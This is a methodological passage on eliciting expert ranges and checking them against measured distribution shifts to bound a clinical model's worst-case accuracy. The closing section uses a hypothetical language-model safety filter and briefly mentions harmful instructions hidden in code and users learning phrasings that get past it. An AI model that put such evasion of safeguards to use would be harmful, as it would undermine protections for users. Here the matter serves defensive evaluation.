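*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) points out that experts may still be poor at putting their uncertainty into numbers. Structured protocols such as IDEA, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate, are designed to help them. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) gives step-by-step instructions for researchers planning trials in rare diseases, and most of the steps also apply to testing rates.

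Jiang and colleagues recommend a panel of 10 to 20 impartial experts who are not involved in the trial. In a model review, that excludes the vendor's staff and whoever at the hospital proposed buying the model. The panel also needs members from the kinds of hospital where the model might be used, since a doctor who has only worked at the test hospital knows little about how much other hospitals differ from it. Jiang and colleagues also advise recording why people decline to take part, in case their reasons are related to the answers they would have given.

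The questions should be about everyday quantities, because doctors can relate a number of patients to their experience more easily than an odds ratio. For example, the experts could estimate how many out of 100 patients like those in group A would get the test at a hospital considering the model. Jiang and colleagues ask about 20 patients, which suits a rare disease but would limit answers about testing rates to steps of five percentage points. Two specialists outside the panel check the wording, and the experts answer a practice question, such as what the temperature will be at noon tomorrow.

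For each rate, the experts give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence, between 50% and 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest. Since different experts choose different levels of confidence, the analyst rescales every range to the same level, usually 80%. If $l$, $u$ and $b$ are the lowest, highest and best values and $c$ is the stated confidence in percent, the new limits are

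$$b - (b-l)\,\frac{80}{c} \quad\text{and}\quad b + (u-b)\,\frac{80}{c}.$$

Suppose an expert gives a best estimate of 22% for group A and is 60% confident that the rate lies between 15% and 35%. The rescaled range runs from 12.7% to 39.3%. Hemming and colleagues chose this formula for its simplicity, and they truncate any limit that falls outside the possible values. They cite earlier research in which people were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level than when they were given one.

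The experts first answer alone. They then see everyone's answers without names, and a facilitator asks why the answers differ. After the discussion, each expert answers again in private, and they don't have to agree. The main purpose is to find misunderstandings and bring out evidence that only some experts had. In Hemming and colleagues' study, one participant cut an estimate from 60 starfish to 0.6 after the discussion. For test orders, experts could easily disagree because some count tests that doctors ordered and others count tests that the laboratory completed.

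### How often experts' ranges contain the truth

Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of starfish on one reef and the number of days with warm water. They randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups and later scored the answers to 13 questions against the measured values. In the first round, the typical participant's 80% ranges contained the true value for 9 of the 13 questions (69%). If the errors are roughly normally distributed, the ranges would have to be about a quarter wider to reach 80%.

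After the discussion, the typical group's combined ranges contained the true value for 77% of the questions, which is one more question out of 13 than before. This is weak evidence that discussion improves ranges, because the gain is small and no comparison group revised its answers without a discussion. The evidence for using a group instead of an individual is stronger. In the second round, six of the eight groups gave more accurate best estimates than three quarters of the individuals did.

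In the study, neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge had any important correlation with accuracy. Other participants had not recommended the people who proved most accurate and best calibrated. A reviewer therefore can't make up for a small panel by choosing famous experts. Large panels don't help much either, since groups of five to nine people did about as well as all 58 who finished. About a quarter of participants dropped out between rounds, so Hemming and colleagues suggest recruiting 10 to 12 people.

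These forecasts were about reefs. Doctors may be better at judging testing rates because they see tests ordered every day. But they see this mostly at their own hospital, and the question is about other hospitals.

### Weighting experts by performance

Roger Cooke's *classical model* tests the experts and gives more weight to those who do well. As *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types* describes it, the experts give the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each quantity. They also answer *calibration questions*, whose answers the analysts know but the experts do not.

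*Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, which covers a World Health Organization study of foodborne disease, explains the scoring. Statistical accuracy is a p-value, the probability of results at least as discrepant as the expert's if their stated percentiles were right. For example, a well-calibrated expert's 5th-to-95th percentile ranges should miss the true value about once in ten questions. They would miss four or more out of ten only 1.3% of the time, so an expert who missed that many would get a very low score. The full accuracy score also uses the number of true values on each side of the expert's median. A second score rewards narrow ranges, but it changes slowly as the ranges narrow, so an expert can't easily compensate for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges.

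In *Expert elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) reviewed 33 applications of the method and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Experts can be inaccurate because they are overconfident or because they consistently guess too high or too low.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared several ways of combining experts' answers, using 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. The baseline gave equal weight to each expert's median. Pooling the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the pool improved predictions by 46%, and pooling them with performance weights improved predictions by 65%. Most of the gain came from pooling distributions, which a reviewer can do without calibration questions.

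Testing performance weights on the same questions used to set them would make the weights look better than they are. To avoid this, Eggstaff and colleagues set the weights on some of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest, for every possible split in 62 studies. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level rise”* cites the results in support of performance weights. The researchers who wrote it use the classical model themselves, and Cooke, who developed the model, co-wrote the comparisons above. Tests by researchers with no connection to the method would be more convincing.

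Jiang and colleagues decided against the classical model because rare diseases offer few known quantities to build calibration questions from. Such questions are easier to build for testing rates, because a reviewer with records from several hospitals can ask the panel to estimate those hospitals' rates and then check the answers.

The choice between averaging and pooling matters most when experts disagree. Suppose one expert's 80% range for a testing rate is 10% to 20%, and another's is 40% to 60%. Averaging the limits gives a range of 25% to 40%, which misses the first expert's range entirely and meets the second's only at 40%. Pooling gives each expert half the weight and produces an 80% range of about 11% to 58%, if each expert's probability is spread evenly within their range and the rest is split equally between the two sides. Pooling is safer for a worst-case estimate because disagreement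 widens the range. The original IDEA protocol recommends averaging, and Jiang and colleagues accept it as a simple option but note that pooling may perform better. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report in an earlier draft that averaging the experts' percentiles adds prediction error, and more so with equal weights than with performance weights.

Asking only for best estimates is riskier still. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that the errors in experts' point forecasts have very fat tails, so a few are enormous and the average may not stabilize as more experts join. The errors are limited for a testing rate, which can't exceed 100%, but there is no such ceiling on an estimate of how many times more common a disease might become.

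Jiang and colleagues describe the *Sheffield Elicitation Framework*, in which experts meet face to face and combine their judgements through discussion instead of arithmetic. They prefer IDEA for rare diseases because it works over video or email and costs less, but they say that nobody can compare the protocols' accuracy where the true values are unknown. For a reviewer with a modest budget, IDEA with pooled distributions seems a reasonable default, with performance weights added if good calibration questions are available.

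### Converting rates to a shift size

The shift parameter for a test order is a change in log-odds. If the panel says that a testing rate of 11% could rise to 23%, the change is

$$\delta = \log\frac{0.23}{0.77} - \log\frac{0.11}{0.89} = -1.21 + 2.09 = 0.88 .$$

This calculation is exact only if every patient starts with the same chance of a test. Suppose doctors test 65% of patients in one tenth of the population and 5% of everyone else, which also gives 11% overall. Adding 0.88 to everyone's log-odds then raises the overall rate to only about 18%, because patients who were already likely to get a test can't become much more likely to get one. Reaching 23% requires $\delta = 1.28$. To find this value, which is unique, the reviewer tries different values of $\delta$ until the average of the shifted probabilities equals the rate the experts gave.

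In the invented hospital from the earlier sections, doctors test 20% of group A and 60% of group B. Suppose the panel concludes that no hospital considering the model tests more than 40% of A or less than 40% of B. These limits are changes in log-odds of +0.98 for A and −0.81 for B. The model's error rate rises with testing in A and falls with testing in B, so accuracy is lowest when both groups are at their limits. The error rate is then $0.4 \times 30\% + 0.6 \times 5\% = 15\%$ in A and $0.4 \times 10\% + 0.6 \times 20\% = 16\%$ in B. The groups are equally large, so worst-case accuracy is 84.5%.

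The share must be 0.5 or less to include a doubling of testing in A. Worst-case accuracy at a share of 0.5 was lower, at 83.5%, because that share also allows testing in B to fall to 20%, which the panel has ruled out.

### Showing the experts the worst shift

Experts may accept each limit on its own but still reject a population that falls within all of them. Thams and colleagues therefore suggest that the reviewer search for the worst shift within the current limits and show it to the experts as a set of rates, along with the estimated loss. If the experts find the shift unrealistic, the reviewer tightens the limits and searches again.

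They illustrate the loop with their simulated hospital, where the model's accuracy is 75% before any shift. The parameter $\delta_0$ changes every patient's log-odds of being tested, and $\delta_1$ adds a further change for sick patients only.

| Round | Limits | Worst shift | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Doctors test all healthy patients and no sick ones | 16% |
| 2 | $\delta_1$ between −1 and 1 | Doctors test nobody | 50% |
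| 3 | $\delta_1 = 0$, $\delta_0$ between −1.05 and 1.05 | Testing falls from 73% to 49% of sick patients and from 27% to 11% of healthy ones | 69% |

After the first round, the limit on $\delta_1$ rules out hospitals that test the healthy instead of the sick. The worst remaining shift is a hospital that does no testing. The model treats the lack of a test as a sign of health, and half the patients are sick, so it is right half the time. The third set of limits rules this out by requiring everyone's log-odds to move together and allowing testing to fall by no more than 20%. The worst shift is then a hospital with a tighter testing budget, which sounds possible.

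Thams and colleagues imagined this exchange to show how the method could work, so it is not evidence that real clinicians would give useful objections or stop at a sensible point.

The last round also shows how easily an expert's limit can be converted into the wrong $\delta_0$. A $\delta_0$ of −1.05 lowers the overall testing rate from 50% to 30%, so the 20% must mean percentage points. A clinician might have meant a fall of one fifth, from 50% to 40%. The limit would then be about −0.51 and, going by the simulation's settings, the worst-case accuracy would be about 73% instead of 69%. Giving the experts both the old and the new rate prevents this confusion.

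### How probable a plausible shift has to be

Two experts can agree that testing in group A could plausibly reach 40% but mean different things. One may think it has happened somewhere, while the other expects it at one hospital in ten. Robust optimisation avoids this ambiguity by defining the set as whatever the decision-maker wants protection against. But without a probability, the calibration tests above can't be used to check whether the experts' ranges are too narrow.

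The four IDEA questions attach a probability to each expert's range, but they don't determine which probability to use. Hemming and colleagues rescaled the ranges to 80% mainly to make the answers comparable during the discussion. The level affects worst-case accuracy. Suppose the limits for the invented hospital are the ends of 80% ranges centred on the current testing rates, and the experts' uncertainty about the log-odds is normally distributed. Widening both ranges to 95% moves the limit for A from 40% to 53% and the limit for B from 40% to 30%, which lowers worst-case accuracy from 84.5% to 82.4%.

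A question to an expert also has to make clear whether a probability describes the expert's uncertainty about the testing rate at one named hospital or the variation in that rate between hospitals. If a vendor sells to 200 hospitals, an 80% range of the variation between them leaves out 40, about 20 of which would lie at the end where the model does worse. Asking how many out of 100 such hospitals test more than 40% of group A makes it clear that the question is about variation between hospitals.

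Whether to use an 80% or a 95% range depends on how much harm a wrong approval would do, which is not a statistical question. The reviewer can ask experts for enough percentiles to calculate both ranges, report both, and leave the choice to whoever sets the approval threshold. Experts' ranges often miss the true value, so a nominal 95% range probably contains it less than 95% of the time.

### Whether experts should see the accuracy first

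Thams and colleagues want experts to see the loss along with the shift. This lets the experts concentrate on the quantities that affect the model most, but they may also choose the range to get the result they want. In the invented hospital, with testing in B at 40% or more, the worst-case accuracy is 84.5% if testing in A can reach 40% and 85.1% if it can reach 35%. If the hospital requires 85%, an expert who likes the model can make it pass by answering 35%. They might do this unintentionally, as Hemming and colleagues list feelings about the consequences among the things that distort judgement.

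The loop also tends to raise the estimate. Over the three rounds, worst-case accuracy rose from 16% to 50% to 69%, and it could not have fallen, because each revision only removed shifts. Looking at the worst shift can show experts that the limits include something implausible, but not that they leave out something plausible, such as a hospital that stops using the test during a supply shortage. Thams and colleagues warn that the estimate will be too optimistic if the specified shifts miss important changes.

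Sturt (2026), in *The Value of Human Expertise*, goes further and does not ask for a limit in advance. He says that beliefs often come as "a *vibe* rather than a numerical assertion". In his example, a company choosing products for a local shop believes that the shop manager's past choices were close to the best possible but cannot say how close. Sturt calculates the worst-case revenue of a new selection for every possible size of that gap and lets the company judge which sizes are realistic. A model review could similarly plot worst-case accuracy against the highest testing rate in group A. Experts would not have to invent a precise limit, and readers who disagree with them could look up the worst-case accuracy for their own limit. However, someone who wants the model approved could still start from the required accuracy and use the curve to choose a limit that meets it.

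Showing the experts the worst shift separately from the model's accuracy avoids most of the trouble. The experts first give their ranges without knowing the accuracy. The reviewer then shows them the worst shift as a set of rates, still without the accuracy, and they may revise their ranges in either direction if they give a reason. The reviewer also asks each expert to describe a realistic hospital that falls outside the limits. Finally, the reviewer shows them the accuracy as a full curve with the agreed range marked on it. Jiang and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration recommends registering an elicitation publicly before carrying it out, and doing this for a model review would make later changes to the range visible. Withholding the accuracy deprives the experts of guidance on which quantities matter, but the reviewer can provide it by choosing the questions.

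### When separate ranges combine badly

The 84.5% figure assumes a hospital that tests group A twice as often as the original hospital and group B a third less often. The panel accepted each rate separately, but nobody asked them about the combination. That combination may never occur if hospitals tend to test both groups more or both groups less. If both groups share a single $\delta$ between −0.81 and +0.98, the worst case is a hospital that tests 40% of A and 80% of B, where accuracy is 86.5%.

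A set built from separate ranges can include combinations of rates that never happen and still leave out many hospitals where just one rate is unusual. If each range has an 80% chance of containing the true rate and the rates are unrelated, the chance that all the ranges contain their true rates is 64% for two rates and 11% for ten.

A limit on the combination deals with both problems. Let $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$ be the standard deviations of the experts' uncertainty about the two changes in log-odds, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the changes. If the uncertainty is normal, the pairs that satisfy

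$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}\left(\frac{\delta_A^2}{\tau_A^2} - \frac{2\rho\,\delta_A\delta_B}{\tau_A\tau_B} + \frac{\delta_B^2}{\tau_B^2}\right) \le 3.22$$

have a joint probability of 80%. Reading the panel's limits as the ends of 80% ranges gives $\tau_A = 0.77$ and $\tau_B = 0.63$. If the changes are unrelated, the worst-case accuracy over this set is 84.1%, slightly lower than with separate ranges. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 85.2%. The limit is a single quadratic one, so the fast search from the previous section still works with the Taylor approximation.

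Few clinicians could estimate $\rho$ directly. Jiang and colleagues face a similar problem when experts estimate outcomes with and without a treatment. Experts tend to base one answer on the other, so the analyst should not treat the answers as independent. Jiang and colleagues recommend a statistical model that links the two, though they admit that it adds complexity.

When there are only a few rates, it may be enough to ask the panel directly about their combination. At the worst point of the separate ranges, doctors test 40% of each group, whereas at the original hospital they test B three times as often as A. The reviewer can ask whether any hospital tests the two groups equally often. If the panel says yes, the worst-case accuracy remains 84.5%. If the panel says that doctors everywhere test B at least twice as often as A, the worst case becomes testing 40% of A and 80% of B, and the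 accuracy is 86.5%.

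## Checking the range against shifts that have been measured

A plausible range is a forecast, and a reviewer can test it against known shifts between hospitals, years or patient groups. The reviewer calculates the size of each shift in the unit the experts used, plots the values and counts how many fall outside the range.

### Comparing the range with other hospitals

For the invented hospital, the panel's range allowed the testing rate to rise from 20% to 40% in group A and fall from 60% to 40% in group B, which gave a worst-case accuracy of 84.5%. Suppose the reviewer obtains testing rates from six other hospitals. The last column shows the model's accuracy at each hospital if only the testing rates differ.

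| Hospital | A tested | B tested | Change in log-odds, A | Change in log-odds, B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 38% | −0.61 | −0.90 | 87.9% |
| 2 | 15% | 52% | −0.35 | −0.33 | 88.2% |
| 3 | 22% | 55% | +0.12 | −0.20 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 24% | 66% | +0.23 | +0.26 | 87.8% |
| 5 | 31% | 58% | +0.59 | −0.08 | 86.5% |
| 6 | 45% | 71% | +1.19 | +0.49 | 85.4% |

The panel's limits were +0.98 for A and −0.81 for B. Hospital 6 is beyond the limit for A and hospital 1 is beyond the limit for B, so the range is too narrow for two of the six hospitals. Yet the model's accuracy at both is above 84.5%. The panel's worst case combines a high rate in A with a low rate in B, a combination found at none of the six hospitals. Across the hospitals, the changes in A and B tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.88, but with only six hospitals the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.25 to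 0.99.

The measured shift should match the model's intended use. If the model will run for ten years, the change from one year to the next is too small a benchmark. In the EuroSCORE example, mortality after heart surgery fell from 4.1% to 2.8% in a decade, a drop of 0.39 in log-odds, or only about 0.04 a year if the fall was steady.

### How much a few sites can support

Suppose the next hospital is effectively a random draw from the same population as the first six. Its shift size is then equally likely to have any rank among the seven, so the chance that it exceeds the largest of the six is 1/7, or 14%. With $n$ past hospitals, the chance is $1/(n+1)$, which falls to 5% with 19 hospitals and 1% with 99. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses the same ranking argument for individual cases.

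Those figures are averages over which hospitals happened to supply records. With six hospitals and 95% confidence, as many as 39% of all hospitals could still have shifts larger than the largest observed, because $0.61^6$ is about 0.05. Comparing every pair of the seven hospitals, including the original, gives 21 comparisons but doesn't help much, because one unusual hospital affects six of them.

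The sepsis study provides only one pair of hospitals, A and B, whose lactate testing rates differ by 0.88 in log-odds. Both hospitals supplied many encounters, so the margin of error on that difference is only about 0.02, apart from rounding in the published rates. But if future hospitals resemble Hospital B, there is an even chance that the next one differs from Hospital A by more than 0.88.

### Why 0.48 and 0.39 differ

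The ordering rates were 11% and 23%, so tested patients were 2.09 times as common at Hospital B, which is possible only at a share of 0.48 or less. In the classical model's worst subpopulations, however, the ordering rate did not reach 23% until the share fell to 0.39.

The 0.48 figure assumes that the reviewer selects patients only to raise the ordering rate. Out of 1,000 patients, 110 had the test, so a group of 480 that includes all of them has an ordering rate of 23%. The worst subpopulation instead contains the patients on whom the model is expected to do worst. At a share of 0.39, it has 390 members, about 90 of whom had the test, so it leaves out about 20 tested patients.

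The fixed variables also limit the ordering rate, because the reviewer must keep the same share of patients with and without sepsis. Suppose, for illustration, that 17 of the 21 sepsis patients (about 80%) had the test. At a share of 0.48, the reviewer can keep only 10 of those 17, and the ordering rate can't exceed 21.5%. The share has to fall to about 0.45 before the rate can reach 23%, even when the selection ignores the model's errors.

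The 0.39 therefore depends on the model. A different model would have a different worst subpopulation, whose ordering rate might reach 23% at a share of 0.3 or 0.45 for the same two hospitals. A reviewer checking an expert's range should start from 0.48, which depends only on the hospitals. Even 0.48 is too high if ordering rose more among some kinds of patient than others, and only patient-level records from Hospital B would show whether it did.

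### Sampling error in an estimated shift size

A single testing rate is easy to measure. A divergence over many kinds of patient is much harder, because every chance difference between two samples looks like a shift. Suppose two hospitals have identical populations, and the reviewer sorts $n$ patients from one and $m$ from the other into $k$ kinds. The estimated chi-square divergence should be zero, but on average it is about

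$$(k-1)\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right).$$

With 1,000 patients from each hospital and four kinds, this is 0.006, which is too small to matter. With 100 kinds, it is about 0.2, nearly half of the 0.46 calculated earlier for the invented hospital's worst testing shift.

Shares are even more sensitive, because they depend on the single largest density ratio. If each of the 100 kinds has about ten patients in each sample, at least one kind will probably look three times as common at the second hospital by chance. A reviewer who treated that difference as real would need a share of 0.33 or less to include it, even though no such shift happened.

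Wasserstein distance has the same problem when there are many variables. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, note that the usual estimate is too high by an amount that shrinks only like $N^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of variables. With 20 variables, halving the error takes about a million times as many patients. Their remedy is to split each sample in half. The distance between two halves of the same hospital's sample is pure noise, so they subtract it. With $S'$ and $S''$ for the halves of one sample and $T'$ and $T''$ for the halves of the other, the estimate is

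$$\sqrt{\left|\tfrac12 W(S',T')^2+\tfrac12 W(S'',T'')^2-\tfrac12 W(S',S'')^2-\tfrac12 W(T',T'')^2\right|}.$$

In their simulations it stayed accurate in high dimensions. But because of the absolute value, identical populations usually still give a small positive distance. The reviewer can run a simpler check, which works for any unit, by repeatedly shuffling patients between the two hospitals at random, recalculating the shift size each time, and seeing whether the real value stands out from the shuffled ones.

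Chen and Xia also built a benchmark with many measured shifts, using data on 180 families of enzymes from a prediction contest. They trained a model on the largest family and treated the other 179 as shifted populations. For each family they calculated an upper bound on the model's error from the measured shift, and the actual errors generally lay just below the bounds. Few reviewers will have data from that many hospitals. Calculating the bounds also required labelled data from each family, so they could explain the errors only after the fact. The families were small too, averaging only 50 samples each out of about 9,000 in all.

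### Estimating a size from one test set

Without records from other hospitals, a reviewer can still look at how much groups within the test set differ. Cauchois and colleagues do this for *prediction sets*, which list every label the model scores as likely enough and should contain the right one in, say, 95% of cases. They want this to hold under any shift up to size $\rho$, and they choose $\rho$ as follows.

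1. Pick a direction in the space of features, such as "older, with lower blood pressure". They either try many random directions or use regression to find one along which the model's predictions get worse.
2. Along that direction, find the slice of cases where the lists most often miss the right label. The slice must contain at least a fraction $\delta$ of all cases.
3. Lengthen the lists until they reach 95% even in that slice. With random directions, this has to hold for most of them.
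4. Find the $\rho$ for which the worst-case calculation gives lists of the same length.

Their reasoning is that future data could well shift as much as the current data already vary. They call the method heuristic.

For accuracy, the equivalent calculation puts the overall error rate and the error rate in the worst slice into the earlier chi-square formula for joint shifts. In the invented hospital these are 12% and, among the tenth of patients who are in group A and had the test, 30%. This gives $\rho = 0.18^2/(0.12 \times 0.88) = 0.31$. (Cauchois and colleagues' own formula has a factor of ½ in the definition of chi-square, which would make it 0.15.)

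This $\rho$ measures only the change in how often the model is wrong. A hospital that saw only tested patients from group A would be at a chi-square distance of 9 from the original, not 0.31. The reviewer can use $\rho$ as a limit on joint shifts, but can't compare it with an expert's range for testing rates or the mix of patients.

The reviewer also has to use judgement to choose $\delta$. If the slice must contain half the patients, the worst slice by group and testing has an error rate of 18%, and $\rho$ falls from 0.31 to 0.03.

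Cauchois and colleagues tested the method on image collections for which other researchers had built new test sets by following the original procedure. Published models made 50% to 100% more errors on the new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, which suggests that a range allowing almost no loss of accuracy is usually too narrow. Ordinary prediction sets designed to contain the correct label 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 contained it 88% of the time on the new images. On ImageNet, sets designed for 90% reached 80%. Estimating $\rho$ from the original data raised both percentages without making the sets much larger.

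In another experiment they fixed $\rho$ at 0.01, roughly the median size of the artificial shifts they had applied to nine regression datasets. Average coverage rose above 95% on five datasets where the ordinary method had fallen short. For one of the five, the measured divergence was 3.65, hundreds of times larger than $\rho$. A large shift can reduce accuracy only slightly if it moves the population toward cases the model handles well, so the loss of accuracy needs to be measured along with the size of the shift.

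### Splitting an observed drop

When a model has already lost accuracy somewhere, the reviewer can ask whether the range would have covered the cause. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split an observed drop into a part from changed inputs and a part from changed outcomes among cases with the same inputs. Let $R_P(X)$ and $R_Q(X)$ be the model's error rates for cases with inputs $X$ in the old and new populations. The rise in error is

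$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{inputs}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{outcomes given inputs}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{inputs}} .$$

$S$ is an artificial distribution made up mostly of cases common in both populations. Its density is proportional to $pq/(p+q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the two populations' input densities. The comparison needs $S$ because error rates can't be compared for a kind of case that only one population contains. In practice, the weights come from a classifier trained to predict which population a case came from.

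The first invented example had 80% emergency patients and 20% ward patients, with error rates of 5% and 30%. If the second hospital, where the split is even, has error rates of 8% and 36%, accuracy there is 78%, down 12 points from 90%. The shared mix is 68% emergency and 32% ward patients. On that mix the error rate is 12.9% with the old rates and 16.9% with the new ones, so the three terms are 2.9, 4.0 and 5.1 points. The first and third terms come from changed inputs and total 8 points. The other 4 points come from higher error rates within each group, which a worst case over the mix of patients leaves out however wide its range.

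Cai and colleagues applied the method to models that predict employment from US census data and to models that classify land use from satellite images.

| Model and shift | Drop from inputs | Drop from outcomes given inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, West Virginia to Maryland | 2.1 points | 6.3 points |
| Employment, people up to 25 to all ages | 17.4 points | 0.0 points |
| Employment, too many people up to 25 to all ages | 7.2 points | 0.3 points |
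| Satellite images, ordinary training | 7.4 points | 0.0 points |
| Satellite images, adversarial training | 1.7 points | 5.3 points |

In the first row, Cai and colleagues deliberately withheld education from the model. People in Maryland tend to be more educated than people in West Virginia, so people with the same recorded features were employed at different rates in the two states. The 6.3 points have a standard error of about one point. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%.

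The change in inputs is usually easier to measure because it requires no labels, but the census rows give no support for using it as a guide to the change in outcomes. In one row the outcome part is three times the input part, and in the other two it is close to zero. Cai and colleagues built these shifts to test their method, so the rows do not show which ratio is typical.

The satellite rows involve the same change of period and region. Adversarial training made the second model represent old and new images similarly. This shrank the drop from inputs and enlarged the drop from outcomes, but the total hardly changed. The split therefore depends on which features the reviewer uses to describe the cases.

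The method works with any set of variables in place of $X$, so the reviewer can use the fixed and changing variables from the worst-case analysis. The middle term then measures the change in error rates that the analysis assumes to be zero. For the two sepsis hospitals, it would show how much of the lost accuracy came from something other than test orders, disease status and demographics. The calculation needs labelled cases from both hospitals and enough overlap between their patients, and it handles only two populations at a time.

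### When the range is wrong

Suppose the reviewer allows a total variation of 0.10 and the real shift is 0.15. A mixture of the old and new populations lies at the limit, 0.05 away from the new one, so the real error rate can exceed the worst-case estimate by at most 5 percentage points. When the range is set in total variation, making it slightly too narrow therefore makes the bound only slightly wrong. Units that permit large changes in rare cases have no such simple rule.

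*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* has a similar result for training with a Wasserstein limit $r$. If the real distance is $D$, the error bound includes a term $L(D-r)$ when $r < D$, where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. This term is zero once $r$ reaches $D$, but a penalty for excessive caution keeps growing with $r$. The paper also examines *robust satisficing*, which replaces the limit with an acceptable loss $\tau$ and chooses the decision with the smallest $k$ for which the loss never exceeds $\tau + k \times \text{distance}$. This method can do better when the direction of the shift is known but its size is greatly underestimated. In an inventory problem, the advantage shrank as the cost of ordering stock in advance rose, and it eventually reversed when the size was overestimated. These results concern choosing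 a decision, so they apply to a fixed model only by analogy.

In *BOKBO*, Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026) measured what happens outside a calibrated range. Their simulated robots generate several candidate actions by adding random noise to one action, then carry out the best candidate or refuse to act. A learned predictor estimates the risk of excessive force. They calibrated the threshold for refusing on noise levels from 0.02 to 0.20, so that at most 5% of executed actions should be unsafe.

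| Noise level | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe executed actions (median) | 4.4% | 5.4% | 6.3% | 8.7% | 11.2% |

The rate passed 5% as soon as the noise left the calibrated range. At 0.25, the robots also acted in 84% of cases, up from 78% under the calibrated conditions, so the safeguard prevented fewer actions when the risk was higher. The median stayed below 5% under three other shifts, including a change to a different set of tasks. These measured rates are better evidence than the paper's theorem, whose proof seems to limit unsafe actions as a share of all decisions, including refusals. Singh and colleagues recommend calibrating on a somewhat wider range than is expected in deployment, for example up to 0.20 if the expected maximum is 0.15.

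Too wide a range can lead buyers to reject a model that is accurate enough. If the invented hospital's buyers require 85% accuracy, they would reject the model because its worst accuracy within the panel's limits is 84.5%, although it would reach at least 85.4% at all six hospitals in the table. Wrongly rejecting a model is harder to discover than wrongly approving one, because the hospital collects no results from a model it rejects.

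### Data or experts

Measured shifts have clear advantages over expert opinion. Experts' ranges tend to be too narrow, as in the reef study, and an expert who wants the model approved can give a range that favours it. Records also show which rates move together. Where records exist, a panel that wants a range narrower than the observed differences should have to explain why, for instance because hospital 6 in the table has a research programme and none of the buyers do.

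However, the ranks in the earlier calculation are equally likely only if the next hospital resembles the past ones. Hospitals that share records are rarely a random sample. Hospital B belonged to the same network as Hospital A, whereas a buyer may be a rural hospital with no data to share. A new guideline or a cheaper test can also change how doctors order tests at all hospitals at once, and differences between hospitals in an earlier year would not reflect that change.

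Experts can know about such changes before any record shows them. If a hospital has had no shortage of lactate tests in ten years, the chance of a shortage in any given year could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. A laboratory manager who knows that the hospital depends on a single supplier has better grounds than the ten-year record for extending the range to cover a shortage.

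## Deployment cases that the test data lack

A laboratory manager can warn of a shortage of lactate tests, but the reviewer still has to estimate the model's accuracy during one. Suppose doctors at the hospital that supplied the test data ordered a lactate test for every severely ill patient. The data then contain no severely ill patients without a lactate result. Reweighting can't account for such patients, because their density ratio would be infinite and there are no recorded answers to weight. No subpopulation of the test patients would include them either.

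### Bounding the unseen fraction

A hypothetical safety filter screens requests to a language model. A reviewer tests it only on harmful requests, so an error is a harmful request that gets through. The filter misses 2% of requests in English, which make up 80% of the test set, and 7% of requests in other languages, for an overall miss rate of 3%.

Suppose experts think that other languages could reach 50% of harmful requests. Reweighting gives a miss rate of 4.5%. The experts also think that up to 5% of requests could be of a kind absent from the test set, such as instructions hidden in computer code. Let $u$ be this unseen fraction and $e_{\text{seen}}$ the worst error rate over the plausible mixes of seen cases. The filter can't miss more than all of the unseen requests, so

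$$\text{worst-case error} \le (1-u)\,e_{\text{seen}} + u .$$

| | English | Other languages | Unseen kind | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 80% | 20% | 0% | 3% |
| Languages shift | 50% | 50% | 0% | 4.5% |
| Languages shift, 5% unseen | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% | at most 9.3% |

The bound assumes nothing about the unseen requests, so it allows for the filter missing every one of them. Lowering it would require an assumption about those requests. The unseen 5% of requests account for more than half of the 9.3%. If the filter has to keep misses to 5%, the unseen fraction can't exceed about 0.5%.

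A few labelled examples help a lot when experts can name the missing kind of request. If the reviewer collects 30 typical requests hidden in code and the filter blocks them all, its miss rate on that kind is below 9.5% with 95% confidence. The bound on its overall miss rate then falls from 9.3% to about 4.8%. This doesn't work for a kind of request that nobody has thought of.

The test set can be used to estimate roughly what share of cases will be of kinds it lacks. The Good-Turing estimate of this share is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the test set, divided by the number of test cases. If 12 of 1,000 test requests are the only ones of their kind, about 1.2% of further requests from the same population will be of unseen kinds. The share may be higher in a different population.

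Whether a case counts as unseen depends on how finely the reviewer sorts the cases. If all the non-English test requests are in French or Spanish, the reviewer should count a request in Swahili as unseen. If the reviewer instead labels it "other languages", reweighting will give it a miss rate of 7%, which was measured only on French and Spanish.

### When the error rate changes

Reweighting also fails if the model's error rate changes on a kind of case that the test data include, as it did for healthy patients when an image classifier was used on an older population. Suppose users learn which English phrasings get past the filter, and its miss rate rises from 2% to 10% in English but stays at 7% in other languages. If half the requests are in English, the filter then misses 8.5% overall, but the reweighted estimate is still 4.5%.

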